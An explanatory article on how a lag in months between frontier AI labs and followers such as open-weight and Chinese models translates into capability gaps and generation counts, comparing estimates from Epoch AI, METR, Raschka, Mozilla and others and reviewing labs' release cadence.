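# How a lag in frontier AI development translates into capability gaps across model generations

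## What a lag, a generation and a capability gap are

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of the most capable models at a given date. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build those models, and other developers follow. Analysts usually express the distance as a lag, the time between the frontier reaching some level of capability and a follower reaching it. The follower may be one company or a whole class of models, such as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese labs make many of the best open-weight models, but Chinese models and open-weight models are not the same group. Alibaba offers access to its Qwen3-Max without publishing the weights, while OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

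With a lag of six months, a follower's models could perform almost as well as the leader's, or they could be several releases behind and much less capable. Which is true depends on how fast the frontier is moving, how often the leading labs release models, and how closely their release dates follow the work inside the labs.

### Two distances on one chart

A follower's lag is the time since the frontier reached the follower's current capability. The capability gap is the difference in measured capability between the two on the same day. On a chart of capability against date, the lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's line to the frontier's, and the capability gap is the vertical distance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measured both for open-weight models between January and May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight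 points on its own index.

The lag is the horizontal distance, and it depends only on when each side reached a given height. It therefore stays the same however the vertical axis is rescaled, as long as better models remain above worse ones. The capability gap changes with every such rescaling. This is a good reason to quote lags in months, but it also means that one cannot tell from a figure in months alone how much capability the follower lacks.

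In practice both lines rise in steps, on release days, so the lag depends on when one measures it. The lag at release is measured on the day the follower's model comes out. The standing lag is measured on any later day, and it grows by a day every day until the follower releases again. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each one matches what the frontier had reached four months before. The lag at release is always four months, but the standing lag climbs to eight before each new release and averages six. Published estimates use both measures. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* plots the lag at release for each open model that beat all earlier open ones, whereas Epoch AI averaged the standing lag day by day for its five months.

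A generation is one step in a leading lab's sequence of main models, and the release interval is the time between consecutive models in that sequence.

### Putting a number on capability

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, makes a poor vertical axis. Frontier models soon score close to 100% on it, and from then on it cannot separate them. Composite indices get round this by combining many benchmarks. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

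score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to the scores that models have actually obtained. Two models can therefore land on one scale even if nobody has run them on the same test, provided that other models link the tests.

The slope is needed because a percentage point represents different amounts of capability on different benchmarks. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, but a rise from 140 to 150 ECI points lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

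Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. It stresses that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. In theory, a ten-point difference means the same anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this by comparing the ECI to IQ. Modelling assumptions fix the size of the intervals, so a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The objection seems right, and it weakens any claim about the size of a capability gap, but not claims about the lag. Another composite, the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis, has the further complication that its component tests change between versions.

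The time horizon is a different kind of measure, with units that are easier to grasp. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, or estimates the time where it has no reliable timings. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, which was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

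In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that their capability score closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). When Epoch AI launched the index, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a ten-point gap would have meant a factor of about four in task length.

Both measures are imprecise when used to compare two particular models. METR (2026) puts the usual error on a time horizon at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. If horizons double every few months, an error of a factor of two can shift an estimated lag by one doubling time.

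### From months to generations and points

Let L be the lag in months, T the release interval of the leading lab in months, and r the growth of the frontier in points per month. Suppose that the frontier rises in a straight line. L months ago it stood where the follower stands now, and since then it has gained r points in each month. Hence

capability gap = r × L.

During those L months the leading lab released a main model every T months, so

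generation gap = L / T.

Each release has to carry the progress of T months, which gives

average jump per release = r × T.

The capability gap is the number of generations multiplied by the average jump, so T cancels and (L/T) × (r × T) = r × L. The release interval affects how many generations the labs' progress is divided into, but not the total amount of progress.

Take a follower six months behind a lab that releases every six months, with a frontier that gains one point a month.

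| Case | Lag (L) | Release interval (T) | Growth per month (r) | Generation gap (L/T) | Average jump (rT) | Capability gap (rL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 months | 6 months | 1 point | 1 | 6 points | 6 points |
| Releases twice as often | 6 months | 3 months | 1 point | 2 | 3 points | 6 points |
| Growth twice as fast | 6 months | 6 months | 2 points | 1 | 12 points | 12 points |
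| Both | 6 months | 3 months | 2 points | 2 | 6 points | 12 points |

If the leading lab starts releasing models twice as often, a follower that was one generation behind becomes two generations behind, even though its capability relative to the frontier hasn't changed. If capability instead grows twice as fast on the same release schedule, the follower is still one generation behind, but the capability gap is twice as large.

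On a scale that grows by doublings, such as the time horizon, the gap is a ratio. With a lag of L months and a doubling time of D months, the frontier's horizon is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. Doubling the growth rate squares this ratio. For example, a six-month lag means a factor of two if the doubling time is six months, and a factor of four if it is three months.

The same formula gives the growth rate if you divide the capability gap by the lag, which is useful for checking published figures. Epoch AI's eight-point gap and four-month lag imply growth of two points a month. But the four-month figure uses a lenient rule, which counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. Under a strict comparison of scores, the lag is six months and the implied growth is about 1.3 points a month.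 The eight-point gap doesn't use the lenient rule, so the six-month lag is the better match for it.

### When the conversion fails

The arithmetic holds under six conditions:

- the frontier grows steadily
- the leading labs release at regular intervals
- every release brings an equal jump
- one scale is valid for leader and follower alike
- release dates track development
- the follower keeps pace

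Real data violate all of them to some degree.

When growth isn't steady, r should be the frontier's average rate over the last L months, not its long-run average. If the frontier gained one point a month in the first half of a six-month lag and two points a month in the second half, the capability gap is nine points, but using the old rate would give six. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several capability measures around the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress may have accelerated again since. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises a METR investigation that put progress at Anthropic in the year to October 2026 at about twice the pace of the year before.

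Irregular releases and unequal jumps both damage the count of generations. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at intervals of between four and fourteen weeks. In Epoch AI's data their scores are 150.0, 149.7, 153.7, 156.1 and 158.2. A follower level with GPT-5 was one generation behind when GPT-5.1 came out and trailed by nothing, and four weeks later it was two generations behind and trailed by almost four points. (The uncertainty interval around each score is about ten points wide, so the smaller steps may be noise.)

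That sequence also leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model that another analyst might reasonably include. What counts as a generation is a matter of choice, and version numbers are a weak guide, so a gap measured in generations means little without a rule for counting them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. By that measure, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little despite being almost three years apart, while GPT-6.2 was a huge improvement on both. Someone who counts only large advances in pretraining would find far fewer generations in those years than someone who counts product launches.

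Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the single scale is a simplification. They found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one that involves images. A follower can therefore be close in one field and far behind in another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates lags ranging from four months for general capability to six or seven for cybersecurity. Bias is a more serious problem than this variation. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively to public benchmarks. Where they do, the follower's line on the chart is too high, and both the lag and the capability gap are underestimated.

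Measuring a lag from release dates can misstate it by months. Epoch AI's records list o3 as published in December 2024 and released in April 2025, so the lag of a rival that matched it later is four months longer when counted from publication. Labs also keep some models unreleased for a time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation covered three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had finished between July and October 2026. The public frontier counts only released models, while the internal frontier also includes those the labs have kept back. If the leaders hold finished models for h months and followers release theirs at once, the lag between the models the two sides have is L + h.

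A steady lag is weak evidence that a follower is keeping up with a recent acceleration at the frontier, because the capability gap can widen for months before the lag does. Suppose a follower is six months and six points behind when the frontier speeds up from one point a month to two, and the follower continues at one. For the next six months, the lag stays the same because the follower is gaining the points that the frontier gained at its old pace. Over the same six months, the capability gap doubles to twelve points. After that, the lag grows by half a month every month.

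### Four readings of a lag

Analysts who disagree about how far behind the followers are usually disagree about which of these quantities has changed. Some say the lag, L, has stayed short and roughly steady, at a few months, and treat it as the number that matters. Others accept that figure but argue that labs now release models faster, so T is shorter and the same lag spans more generations. Others focus on r and argue that the frontier now gains more capability per month, so the same lag means a larger capability gap however releases are counted. Still others distrust the dates because they think the strongest models spend months inside the labs before release, so public releases understate the lead.

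These views are compatible. L can stay the same while T falls, r rises and the labs hold more back. The disagreement is then about how far each of these changes has gone and which of them should matter for a given decision.

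## The view that the lag is short and steady

Most published estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind the public frontier. People who think the lag is short and steady treat that range as the main fact about followers. Since mid-2024, the leading open models have come from Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models. At launch, they have usually matched a level of performance a closed model had reached two to six months earlier.

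Measuring the lag in months lets people compare estimates from unrelated scales. A gap of eight ECI points can't be averaged with a ratio of 1.74 between two time horizons, but lags of four months and 4.4 months clearly agree. When a frontier model gains a new ability, the lag is also a first guess at how soon anyone will be able to download a model that has it.

The estimates agree less well than the headline figures suggest, though, because the analysts count in different ways.

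### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is the average of the lags it calculated for each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the top-scoring model at the time was not significantly better than this open model. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

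ECI scores are fitted to benchmark results, so slightly different results would have given slightly different scores. To judge whether one model scored "significantly" higher than another, Epoch AI resampled its data. It drew results at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that a new dataset held some results twice and others not at all. It then fitted the index again and repeated the procedure. Epoch AI compared the open model with every earlier leader within the same refit, so a refit that raised every model's score would barely change the comparison.

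The open model counts as level with an earlier leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, a threshold that is easier to meet when scores are noisy. Four months is therefore best read as about the shortest lag that the benchmark data leave plausible. The six months that Epoch AI gets by requiring a strictly higher score is closer to a central estimate.

The average capability gap of eight points, which doesn't depend on this rule, has a 90% confidence interval from seven to 11 points.

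One release makes the effect of the rule concrete. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. These are some of the closed models that came before it:

| Closed model | Release date | ECI score | Days before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 256 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 153 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 130 |
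| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 46 |

The lag at release is the time since the release of the first model in the table that Kimi K2.6 had not caught. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but was almost two points short of Gemini 3 Pro, which puts the lag at 153 days, or about five months. But the uncertainty intervals of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap heavily. If the two count as level, the lag falls to 130 days. If GPT-5.2 Pro also counts as level, it falls to 74 days, less than half the original figure.

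No closed model in the table had reached Kimi K2.6's level before November, so counting from the release of GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 had beaten, overstates the lag at more than eight months.

A plain comparison has its own weakness, because small differences in score can change the measured lag by months. Z.ai, another Chinese lab, released GLM-5.1 two weeks before Kimi K2.6. It scored 149.94, which is 0.06 points below GPT-5, so by this method it was eight months behind. Kimi K2.6 scored less than two points higher and was five months behind. That difference in score is too far inside the margin of error to justify a three-month difference in lag. Some tolerance for noise prevents such jumps, but 5% is a rather large tolerance.

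The same table also shows that the capability gap and the lag can grow at different rates. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by about six points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the capability gap grew to almost eight points while the lag grew by three days. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from the end of that month, shows the same order on the firm's own index. Kimi K2.6 scored 54, tied for the lead among open models, while the best models from Google and Anthropic scored 57 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. Six points on that index do not represent the same amount of capability as six points on the ECI.

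All these scores are based largely on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the lag looks longer on private tests, at eight to ten months compared with four to six on public ones.

### Why the same organisation also reports three months and seven

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It estimated the average capability gap at seven points, with an interval of zero to 14.

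There is little evidence that open models slipped by a month between the two estimates. The later estimate of four months lies well inside the earlier interval, and the two analyses used different methods. The October analysis measured the lag at each level of the ECI and averaged over levels, so each point of capability had equal weight, whereas the May analysis gave equal weight to each day. The October figures also left out some recent open models, such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, because nobody had yet run them on enough benchmarks. Epoch AI warned that this probably made the latest gap look larger than it was.

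The lags in the October analysis vary widely around their average. DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched GPT-4 only after about 14 months, scoring one point lower. In the summer of 2024, by contrast, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so there was no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. A lag that goes from 14 months to zero isn't steady in the ordinary sense. The claim of steadiness is more plausible for the period after that, where it means that the lag keeps returning to a range of a few months.

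Epoch AI's comparison of countries gives a longer lag. Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For each day, it measured how long ago the best American model had scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. It excluded the first model in each country's series because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier.

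Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, as Epoch AI points out, so the two comparisons cover much the same models. Much of the difference between three months and seven must therefore come from how the lag is counted. A tolerance of one point is stricter than the 5% rule. The national comparison also leaves out Llama 3.1 405B, which is American, and so excludes the months when the open lag was zero. Because it counts days, it also gives full weight to the long wait for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, which lasted until May 2024.

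The average of seven months is also a poor guide to the lag on any one date. When Epoch AI published that comparison, with data up to December 2025, no Chinese model had yet overtaken o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The lag at that point was therefore at least eight months on a strict count. Kimi K2.6, released four months later, was five months behind.

### The lag at release and the standing lag

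The AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka gives more recent figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open model, he looked back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

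By this method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. The models are listed in order of release, from July 2024 to December 2026, and their lags show no obvious trend. These results support the view that the lag has been short for more than two years. Whether it has also been steady depends on how much variation the term allows, since the lags range from two months to almost six.

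Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model when Raschka published his figures on 3 December. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December the standing lag, counted from 1 September to that date, had grown to 93 days, although the model had not changed.

The standing lag will keep growing until an open model scores above 337, and then it will drop. Raschka's 64 days and Epoch AI's four months therefore don't show that the lag narrowed between May and November, because Raschka's figure is the low point of a cycle and Epoch AI's is an average over several cycles.

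The same thing can distort a comparison between two followers. On 3 December Raschka put Ergo, the best American open model, 177 days behind, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Ergo's weights had been out for two days and Kimi K3.1 Pro's for 29. At release, Ergo was 175 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so the difference was closer to four months.

The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised the weights for later, according to the Chinese technology news site ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The lag is 53 days when counted from the launch, which is the better measure of how far behind Moonshot's researchers were. For someone who wants to download the model, the right figure is 64 days.

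These figures don't mean that Kimi K3.1 Pro could do everything Fable 5.1 could. In the benchmark results that ITHome reproduced, Kimi scored 65.7 to Fable's 57.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, but 39.4 to Fable's 55.1 on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions. Kimi ranked first among open models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which draws on models' performance in real users' sessions. An index combines such results into one number, so a lag in days calculated from it doesn't account for anything the index leaves out.

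When Moonshot launched the previous model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. His estimate allowed for the model doing better on benchmarks than in practical use. Raschka's method gives about three months for the same model. Mowshowitz also noted that its preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. This is good evidence that the lag is steady, since many people at the time took Kimi K3 for a sudden leap.

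### Estimates from a government institute and from time horizons

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that open models lag by four to seven months. That range includes both of Epoch AI's figures for 2026, a lenient estimate of four months and a strict estimate of six.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches almost the same number by a different method. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons for open and closed models and found that open models lag by about 4.4 months. It also estimated that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. From these figures, it calculated that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74).

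This is useful support because time horizons measure something different from an average of benchmark percentages, but it is weaker than the decimal point suggests. The usual error on a single model's horizon is a factor of two, which at this pace equals five and a half months, more than the whole lag. Fitting a trend through many models reduces the error but can't remove errors the models share. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

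Mozilla's growth rates are hard to reconcile with a steady lag, which requires open and closed models to improve at the same rate. Mozilla estimates that open models double their horizon every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling on closed ones each month. They are 0.8 of a doubling behind, so they would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Either the lag is about to disappear or at least one of the two rates is a temporary effect of the models in the sample. The record of an earlier forecast favours the second explanation.

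### The forecast that the lag would reach zero

In the first half of 2026, a chart circulated online showing open models' lag shrinking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since around the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the decline and extended it. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after he wrote.

That date has passed, and the lag did not reach zero. On 3 December Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. He used a different index from the same firm, so this does not test the forecast exactly, but a 31-point gap makes it hard to argue that the lag had closed.

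Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not believe the forecast himself. He repeated the analysis on each of 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and averaged the lags. The line through those averages was almost flat, at just under five months for the entire period. Open models' lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index, but had grown moderately on most of the other tests. He suggested that the headline index is an incomplete measure of the lag.

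This is some of the best evidence for a steady lag, but the average lag stayed flat because a large fall in one field offset smaller rises in many others. Open models caught up in writing software and fell slightly further behind in most other uses.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, had voiced a similar suspicion in his newsletter Interconnects. He thought it more likely that the Intelligence Index was somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier than that open models were closer to it than ever. He expected open models to stay close only in coding, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works, which provides good training signals.

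Even on the headline index, the straight-line trend was too fragile to extend. Using that index, yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the lag at release peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, fell to a record low of 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and stood at 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June. A line from the peak through DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches zero in September 2026. A line from the same peak through GLM-5.2, released less than two months after DeepSeek V4 Pro, reaches zero around March 2027, so one more model moved the forecast by half a year.

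Assuming that a lag falls at a constant rate is also a problem, because the trend would continue past zero and put open models ahead by a month, then two. To go from ten months behind to three, a follower has to repeat more quickly what others have already done. But to close the last three months, it has to do some things before anyone else, and much of what helps a follower doesn't help with that.

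### What happens when the index changes

On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 scored 57 in July 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-September Kimi K3 scored 44 and the new Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53. Kimi K3's score fell 13 points although the model had not changed, and the gap between it and the leading Claude model grew from three points to nine.

Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.3 of the index, which uses a different set of tests, and Anthropic had released a better model. No one can separate the two effects using the published scores. Tom's Hardware rightly warns that the new numbers are not comparable with those Mozilla used. Mozilla's snapshot, which had the best open model three points behind the leader, dates from 1 September, the day Fable 5.1 came out, according to Raschka. The same snapshot taken two weeks later would have shown a larger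 gap.

ECI scores have changed too, though less visibly. In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the average open-closed gap of seven points to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which was almost six points in that month's scores. In the May 2026 scores that difference is less than three points, and Epoch AI instead compares its gap of eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5 scores 150 in both sets, so o3's score rose. New benchmark results account for some of the change. Some may also come from how Epoch AI handles a model's reasoning settings, which had separate scores in October and share one score in the later table.

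A new version of an index does not affect a lag measured in months if it only stretches the scale. But revisions also reorder the models, which changes the lag. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K2.6 two points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out four days after Kimi K2.6. In June, using version 4.1 of the index, yaroslavvb counted DeepSeek V4 Pro as better than every earlier open model. The record low lag of 2.2 months is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would not have been on the list under the April scores.

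A fixed index avoids such reversals among recent models but hardly distinguishes the models of 2023, which all score near the bottom on tests hard enough for those of 2026. yaroslavvb had to remove Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, by hand because the index placed it above stronger open models that were already available, such as Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B.

The uncertainty is largest for older releases, such as DeepSeek V3 from December 2024. On version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, it only matched Claude 3 Opus and was 9.8 months behind. In *are open models catching up*, the research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks and found the model level with GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. In Epoch AI's scores from October 2025, DeepSeek V3 is more than two points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held the top place until September 2024, so the lag is three and a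 half months. A single model's lag can thus range from three and a half to almost ten months depending on the index, so the difference between Epoch AI's three months in 2025 and its four months in 2026 is too small to count as a change.

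## The view that the same lag now spans more generations

Even if the lag has stayed at a few months, followers may now be more generations behind, because the leading labs release models much more often. A five-month lag is less than half a generation if the leading lab releases one main model a year, but two and a half generations if it releases one every two months.

This view is easier to check than most claims about the lag because release dates are public, but it is hard to decide which releases count as generations. Depending on that choice, the same lag can span anywhere from less than half a generation to three generations.

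### The release record

OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to Epoch AI's records. That is a gap of 1,020 days, or about 33 and a half months, so a five-month lag was about a seventh of a generation. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) gives the gap as 29 months, which doesn't fit those dates.

The table below lists each new top model that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released in their main general-purpose lines since the spring of 2025. For OpenAI, these are the numbered GPT models, excluding the higher-priced Pro versions, the cheaper versions and specialised models such as GPT-5.3 Codex. For Anthropic, they are the Claude Opus models until June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 as the most capable model it had made generally available, and the Fable models after that. For Google, they are the Gemini Pro models. The numbers in brackets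 are the days since the lab's previous main model.

| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025 |
| GPT-5.1, 13 November 2025 (98) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 (111) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 (232) |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 (28) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 (73) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 (93) |
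| GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 (84) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 (70) | |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 (49) | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 (42) | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 (77) | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 (12) | |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 (56) | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 (84) | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 (75) | Claude Fable 5.2, by 17 November 2026 (77 at most) | |

The dates up to August 2026 come from Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra's date is the day a limited set of organisations first got access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's date comes from endoflife.date, which tracks software versions. Raschka dates Fable 5.1 to 1 September. Fable 5.2 must have been out by 17 November, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model with it.

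OpenAI made its first five releases in 259 days. Over the whole period, OpenAI and Anthropic each released eight main models, on average 67 days apart.

The Google column runs to 13 August 2026, when Epoch AI's table ends. Google released no Pro model in the six months before that date, but released three models in its cheaper Flash line. The last, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1 on the ECI, against 154.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rule based on the Pro line excludes this gain, which a rule based on each lab's best score would count.

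Similar judgements affect the other two columns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a mid-sized model, but it scored higher than Opus 4.1 when it came out in September 2025. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, came close to Fable 5 at half the price. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026 as a lower-cost alternative to GPT-6 Astra. Adding those two Claude models to Anthropic's list, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.3 Codex to OpenAI's, would lower both averages to 52 days.

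Before this period, the intervals were much longer. After GPT-4, OpenAI released its next three main models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1, an average of about seven months apart, with o1 coming out in December 2024. It then released o3 after 120 days and GPT-5 after another 113. Anthropic released a new best model about every four months between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later.

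Both labs have therefore shortened their release intervals a great deal since 2024. But OpenAI's five intervals ending in 2026 (84, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days) show no further shortening.

### Fourteen months in 2024 and five months in 2026

DeepSeek-V2's 14-month lag behind GPT-4 was the longest in Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo during that time, and GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, six days after DeepSeek-V2 came out. The lag therefore spanned one OpenAI release, or two if GPT-4o is included.

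Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, a lag of 153 days counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro. In those five months, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6. The lag was little more than a third as long as in 2024, but it spanned about three main releases from each lab.

This contrast is the best argument for the view, though the counting method exaggerates it. Anthropic also released three models in the 14 months after GPT-4: Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. The first two were weaker than GPT-4, and DeepSeek-V2 outscored both when it came out, so it was not behind either of them.

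It makes more sense to count the leading lab's main models that score higher than the follower's. If DeepSeek-V2 counts as level with GPT-4, it was one model behind both Anthropic and OpenAI, then two behind OpenAI six days later. Kimi K2.6 beat Opus 4.5, so it was two models behind Anthropic. It was also two behind OpenAI, or three after GPT-5.5 came out. On this count, followers went from one or two generations behind to two or three, while their lag fell from 14 months to five.

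The 14-month figure also depends on the version of the index. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.6 points below GPT-4, and the first Chinese model to score higher than GPT-4 is Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024. The lag would then be 18 months, during which OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and an early version of o1. That is about one release every six months of lag, still less frequent than the rate of roughly one every two months in spring 2026.

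The number of generations also depends on which leading lab is used for comparison. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in the September data. At its release in July 2026, it trailed two of OpenAI's main models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two of Anthropic's (Opus 4.8 and Fable 5), which put it two generations behind both labs. But it scored slightly higher than anything Google had released by then.

### Which labs have sped up

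In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, remarked that Anthropic and OpenAI, but no other labs, appeared to be releasing models and products faster. He suggested that this would be expected if AI had begun to help with its own development. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checks the remark against release dates since early 2023. In the four quarters to mid-2026, Anthropic made six major releases, roughly triple its earlier rate, and OpenAI made five, more than double its earlier rate. Google's pace was flat through 2025, but it caught up in the second quarter of 2026 and finished with four. DeepSeek made two and did not speed up.

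Six releases a year is one every 61 days, and five is one every 73 days, both close to the 67 days in the table above. The agreement is reassuring, but SwiftAlerts' rule of excluding "point releases" is less strict than it sounds, since its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Segreto's larger count covers 67 flagship models from seven labs. The average gap between consecutive releases across all the labs fell from 38 days in 2023 to eight in the first half of 2026. He points out that most of that fall is a composition effect. If eight labs each release a model every two months, a new model appears about once a week, even though no lab has sped up. This effect doesn't change how many generations a follower is behind a single leading lab.

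His figures for individual labs are the ones that matter here:

| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 days | 55 days | 29 days |
| OpenAI | 103 days | 52 days | 35 days |

In all the analyses, the intervals about halved between 2024 and 2025, but the results for 2026 differ. Segreto's intervals keep shrinking, whereas those between main models do not, most likely because he includes more of the secondary models, which both labs now release in large numbers. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) counted every model from the major labs in the Artificial Analysis catalogue and found about 20 a month, with no upward trend since November 2025 (*Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*). Overall, the evidence points to a large change in 2025 that has not clearly continued.

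Segreto's plausible explanation is that labs used to save up their improvements for a big annual launch, and then began to release them in smaller instalments. A lab can make that change only once, so to halve the interval between releases again, it would need another way to speed up, such as shorter training runs or automated research.

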